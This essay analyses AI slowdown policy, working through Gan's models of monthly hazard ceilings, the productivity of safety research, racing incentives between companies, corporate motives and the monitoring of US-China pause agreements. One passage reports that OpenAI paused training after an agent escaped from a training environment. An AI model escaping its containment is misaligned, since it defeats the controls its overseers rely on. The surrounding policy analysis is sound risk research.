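Supporters of pacing often promise two things at once: that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will not be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises. His ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, shared among three companies. His limit on delay is 12 months, which applies to every level of capability on the way to superintelligence as well as to the last. The argument has four steps:

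1. Without safety research, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. A model like that would cause a catastrophe within a month 94 percent of the time. Its hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take 17.2 months.
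4. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the second promise allows 12 more, so there are 30 months available. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, nobody can keep both promises by any method.

Research that is 0.57 times as productive as assumed does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that allows for both the safety research and the final model. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develops AI at the original full speed. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can continue safety research. This plan works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a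 workable plan nor proved that none exists.

If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. If productivity is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance, and the chance at full speed is somewhat higher than 75 percent.

The ceiling alone gives much weaker protection. A company that stayed exactly at 0.0492 a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The 8 percent comes from a plan whose hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time. A law that sets only a monthly limit could look strict and still permit roughly the same risk as going at full speed. A budget for total hazard over the whole takeoff would prevent this.

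### Which of Gan's numbers are judgments

Besides the 75 and 40 percent risks discussed earlier, Gan takes three inputs from the AI Futures Project's example: the 18-month takeoff, the three companies, and the year a rival would need to catch up. These are also forecasters' judgments. Gan adds his own assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months and that half the hazard comes from using models and half from advancing to stronger ones.

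At the productivity that Gan fitted to the forecasters' figures, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The threshold of 0.57 requires it to remove at least 4.8 percent, and 0.69 requires about 5.8 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of research actually removes, and it could be near zero.

Gan's plan also assumes that knowledge from early models stays useful for later ones. That may not hold, since Conjecture warns that what is safe in one model may be unsafe in the next. If half the knowledge fades as models improve, the plan needs more productive research than Gan assumes. A 12-month pause does the most good at the start of the takeoff if knowledge lasts. But if knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30.

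A pause can also come too late. In the basic scenario, an extra month of ordinary safety research stops being worthwhile about 16 months into the 18-month takeoff, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep around and little of the takeoff is left to make safer. A pause that gives all computing power to customers stops being worthwhile a month earlier.

Because research productivity is so uncertain, a regulator has to choose between compute minimums, which fix the dates but let the risk vary, and a ceiling on the hazard, which lets the delay vary instead. Gan's ceiling takes 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

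The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo studied how to regulate a technology when nobody knows how people will learn about its dangers. As Gan summarises it, their 2026 paper shows that an *adaptive speed limit*, which changes as evidence comes in, gives the best guarantee in the worst case. If good evidence takes five years to arrive, a fixed one-year limit lets developers hurry while everyone is still ignorant of the dangers. If reassuring evidence arrives in three months, the same limit holds developers back for nine months longer than necessary. OpenAI's evolving limits and the agency's power to lengthen Amodei's waiting period are both adaptive in this sense, provided that the limits and the waiting period actually change in response to evidence.

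### The benefits people would give up

Slowing down also delays any benefits of AI. Under Gan's plan, customers get no computing power for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as he assumes, a version that spends 7.5 months on safety first leaves an 8 percent risk and reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent, though customers still lose about half the value over the first two years.

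Bostrom estimates that 62 million people die each year, so a benign superintelligence that prevented half of those deaths would have saved 31 million people in the year that Gan's plan delays it. But the plan also removes about 94 percent of the cumulative hazard. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the delay saves more lives on average than it loses whenever the risk at full speed is above about 0.4 percent. Most of the surveyed researchers would put the risk higher than that. The objection about lost benefits is therefore weak against a delay that works as well as Gan's, but it becomes strong if safety research achieves little during the delay.

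### Whether the companies mean it

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American reported on Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown, made in June 2026, days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Some sceptics saw the call as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. When Amodei announced his 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. Investors evidently did not expect the promise to cost the company much, although other news may also have moved the price.

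A company's motive for supporting a waiting period doesn't determine whether the period would be useful or long enough. But a selfish motive is a reason to distrust details that the company controls, such as which models count as advancing the frontier. A company could train its models in steps too small to count, or describe capability research as safety work, which the 14-day rule exempts. Embedded evaluators could catch both tricks if they are free to publish what they find, but METR's experience with redactions at Anthropic shows that this freedom is not guaranteed.

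Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That weakens the charge that he wants to crush small competitors, but a start-up that caught up with Anthropic would have to follow rules that Anthropic had helped write. Some of the promised steps do involve sacrifice, because six weeks is a long time when, by Amodei's account, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

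### What one company can achieve alone

Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever the drawbacks and whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against.

Economic models of the AI race suggest that one company slowing down alone helps, but not much. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they finish the takeoff in 18 months. A rule holding all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 percent to about 4 percent. When only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only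 part of the way, so the risk falls much less.

Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the 18 months, so that figure is an input. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on all the judgments in the scenario. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, competition for the prize still explains a large part of the gap between racing and a common rule. The model also leaves out the second half of SURA. A company that stopped and said why might persuade a government to impose the common rule, which could matter far more than the company's own restraint.

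Safety requirements alone do not remove companies' reason to race. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or speed limit. In the model, each company still gains as much as before from going faster, and forcing all of them to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety lowers the risk only to 54 percent.

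Other racing models support the same conclusion. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 that a large prize for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms race for ever if the danger is low but not if it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. This last result favours embedded evaluators and published measurements, which don't slow anything directly but make mutual restraint easier by letting each company see that the others are keeping to it.

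OpenAI's behaviour fits the models. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable AI systems "at a real competitive cost". It also argues for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

### What a rival country would do

Critics of pacing often warn that it would let China take the lead. Amodei rejects stopping altogether partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. He estimates that the United States is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The delay of about ten weeks from Anthropic's voluntary steps would use up part of that lead, and Gan's 12-month plan could use up all of it.

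A six-month lead may last more than six months if the leader slows down. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies learn from American models, by training on their answers or by stealing methods, so a slowdown in America would slow them as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress this way. It takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The 12 months is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the 81 percent comes from fitting the model to it, so the paper illustrates the argument but does not confirm it.

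The choice of rule matters more when the other country keeps racing. In the same model, a monthly risk ceiling and a lag on research models lower the leader's risk but raise the world's. One of these two rules is the AI Futures Project's favourite option. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when both countries have very dangerous systems. Compute minimums spread the delay more evenly.

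An agreement between the two countries would avoid this, but it becomes harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so each month a country that cheats could reach the frontier, which the pause holds fixed, more quickly. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. As this time shrinks, each side has less time to respond to cheating and must pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

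*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for the two countries, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. That is nearly twice as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's example, even if monitoring costs half as much. Because growth in computing power shortens the response time, a pause of that length would probably have to limit chip production as well as chip use.
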